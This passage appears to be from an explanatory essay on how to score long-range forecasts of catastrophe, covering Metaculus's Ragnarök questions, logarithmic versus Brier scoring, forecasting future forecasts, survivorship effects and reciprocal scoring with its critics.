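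The floor matters less in the Ragnarök series because readers multiply the answers. Someone who entered 1 percent on the overall question, a cause question and its severity question implied a one-in-a-million risk of near extinction from that cause. With the new floor, the lowest implied risk is one in a billion. Forecasters don't seem to answer below 1 percent very often. On the severity question for natural pandemics, for example, the median and the lower quartile are both 1 percent.

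Metaculus replaced its old points with the Baseline and Peer scores in November 2023. The old points also rewarded honest forecasts on average, but they were hard to interpret because they mixed comparisons with chance and with other forecasters. Metaculus kept the logarithmic rule because it is more sensitive to rare events than the Brier score. If an event happens, a forecaster who said 0.1 percent scores only 0.018 worse than one who said 1 percent on the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1. On the Baseline score, the difference is more than 330 points.

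None of this gets forecasters their points sooner. Metaculus has considered ranking people by the forecasts they hold when a tenth of a question's life has passed, so that they wouldn't have to keep updating. The overall question reached that point in late November 2026, but Metaculus would still need the outcome to calculate a score. It also has a spot score, which counts only the forecast standing at one chosen time. For Tamay's AI cause question that time was 14 October 2018, the day after it opened, so the score will leave out nearly everyone who has answered since.

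### Asking what a later forecast will be

One proposed repair is to ask what probability people will give in five years to a catastrophe by 2100. That question resolves in five years, and a consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average probability they expect to hold later. Suppose they see a three-in-four chance that their estimate will fall to 5 percent and a one-in-four chance that it will rise to 25 percent:

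0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10%

Forecasters' estimate today should be 10 percent. They could repeat the step, predicting now what people in 2031 will predict about the 2036 forecast, and so on. About 15 steps would reach 2100.

Metaculus tried a version of this a few weeks after the series began, when it asked whether the site would still predict in 2040 that AI poses a global catastrophic risk (Metaculus, 2018). The question closes on 1 January 2040 and is scheduled to resolve that July. The community prediction is 85 percent, based on 145 forecasters, and the middle half of their forecasts runs from 65 to 90 percent. An earlier reading, with 108 predictions, was 74 percent.

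Even on this shorter question, forecasters won't get feedback for more than 13 years. The question also has a yes-or-no answer, so the 85 percent is the chance that AI will still count as a catastrophic risk in 2040, not the size of that risk.

Later forecasters may also repeat today's mistakes. If forecasters in 2040 overestimate the risk as much as today's do, people who correctly predict that error will score well. Forecasters with a stake in the 2040 result could also influence it, since a few dozen new forecasts just before the deadline could move the answer to a question like the AI cause question.

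The problem of survival also applies here, because only survivors can make the later forecast. Suppose the risk of extinction by 2100 is 10 percent, of which 2 percentage points come from the next five years. If humanity survives those years, the remaining risk is 8/98, or about 8.2 percent. Someone who correctly predicts the survivors' forecast will say 8.2 percent and leave out the near-term danger, so a separate question has to cover the next five years.

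### Scoring forecasters on each other's answers

Reciprocal scoring can give forecasters feedback within days. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes randomly assigning highly accurate forecasters to separate teams and asking each team to predict the other's median answer. A team that expects the other to study the evidence carefully should do the same, since the truth is their common reference point. The organisers can score a forecast about 2100 as soon as both teams have answered.

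The method works only if the teams have no easier way to match each other's forecasts than doing the research. They could collude, or all settle on an obvious number. Karger and colleagues therefore want ground rules that make these strategies impractical or unattractive. They call the result a "silver standard", to use alongside questions with real outcomes. They would trust it only where it reduces noise or bias or helps to predict what actually happens. Their plan pairs each long-range question with a reciprocal one, so that researchers can eventually compare the two kinds of accuracy.

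Reciprocal scoring has done well in some practical tests, including one on the effects of COVID-19 policies, where it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The XPT later used it for risks up to 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this success carries over to AI catastrophe, because the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and extra effort may not help if there is little evidence to find.

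They also point out that the published XPT medians give future participants an easy number to copy. Suppose a team believes the risk is 10 percent but expects the other team to start from a published figure of 3 percent and hardly adjust it. The first team should answer close to 3 percent to score well. The two teams would agree more closely without having learned anything about the risk.

The problem would be worse on Metaculus because the question page shows the community prediction, which anyone could copy. The site would have to hide the prediction until people had answered, but earlier community predictions on the Ragnarök questions would still be easy to find.
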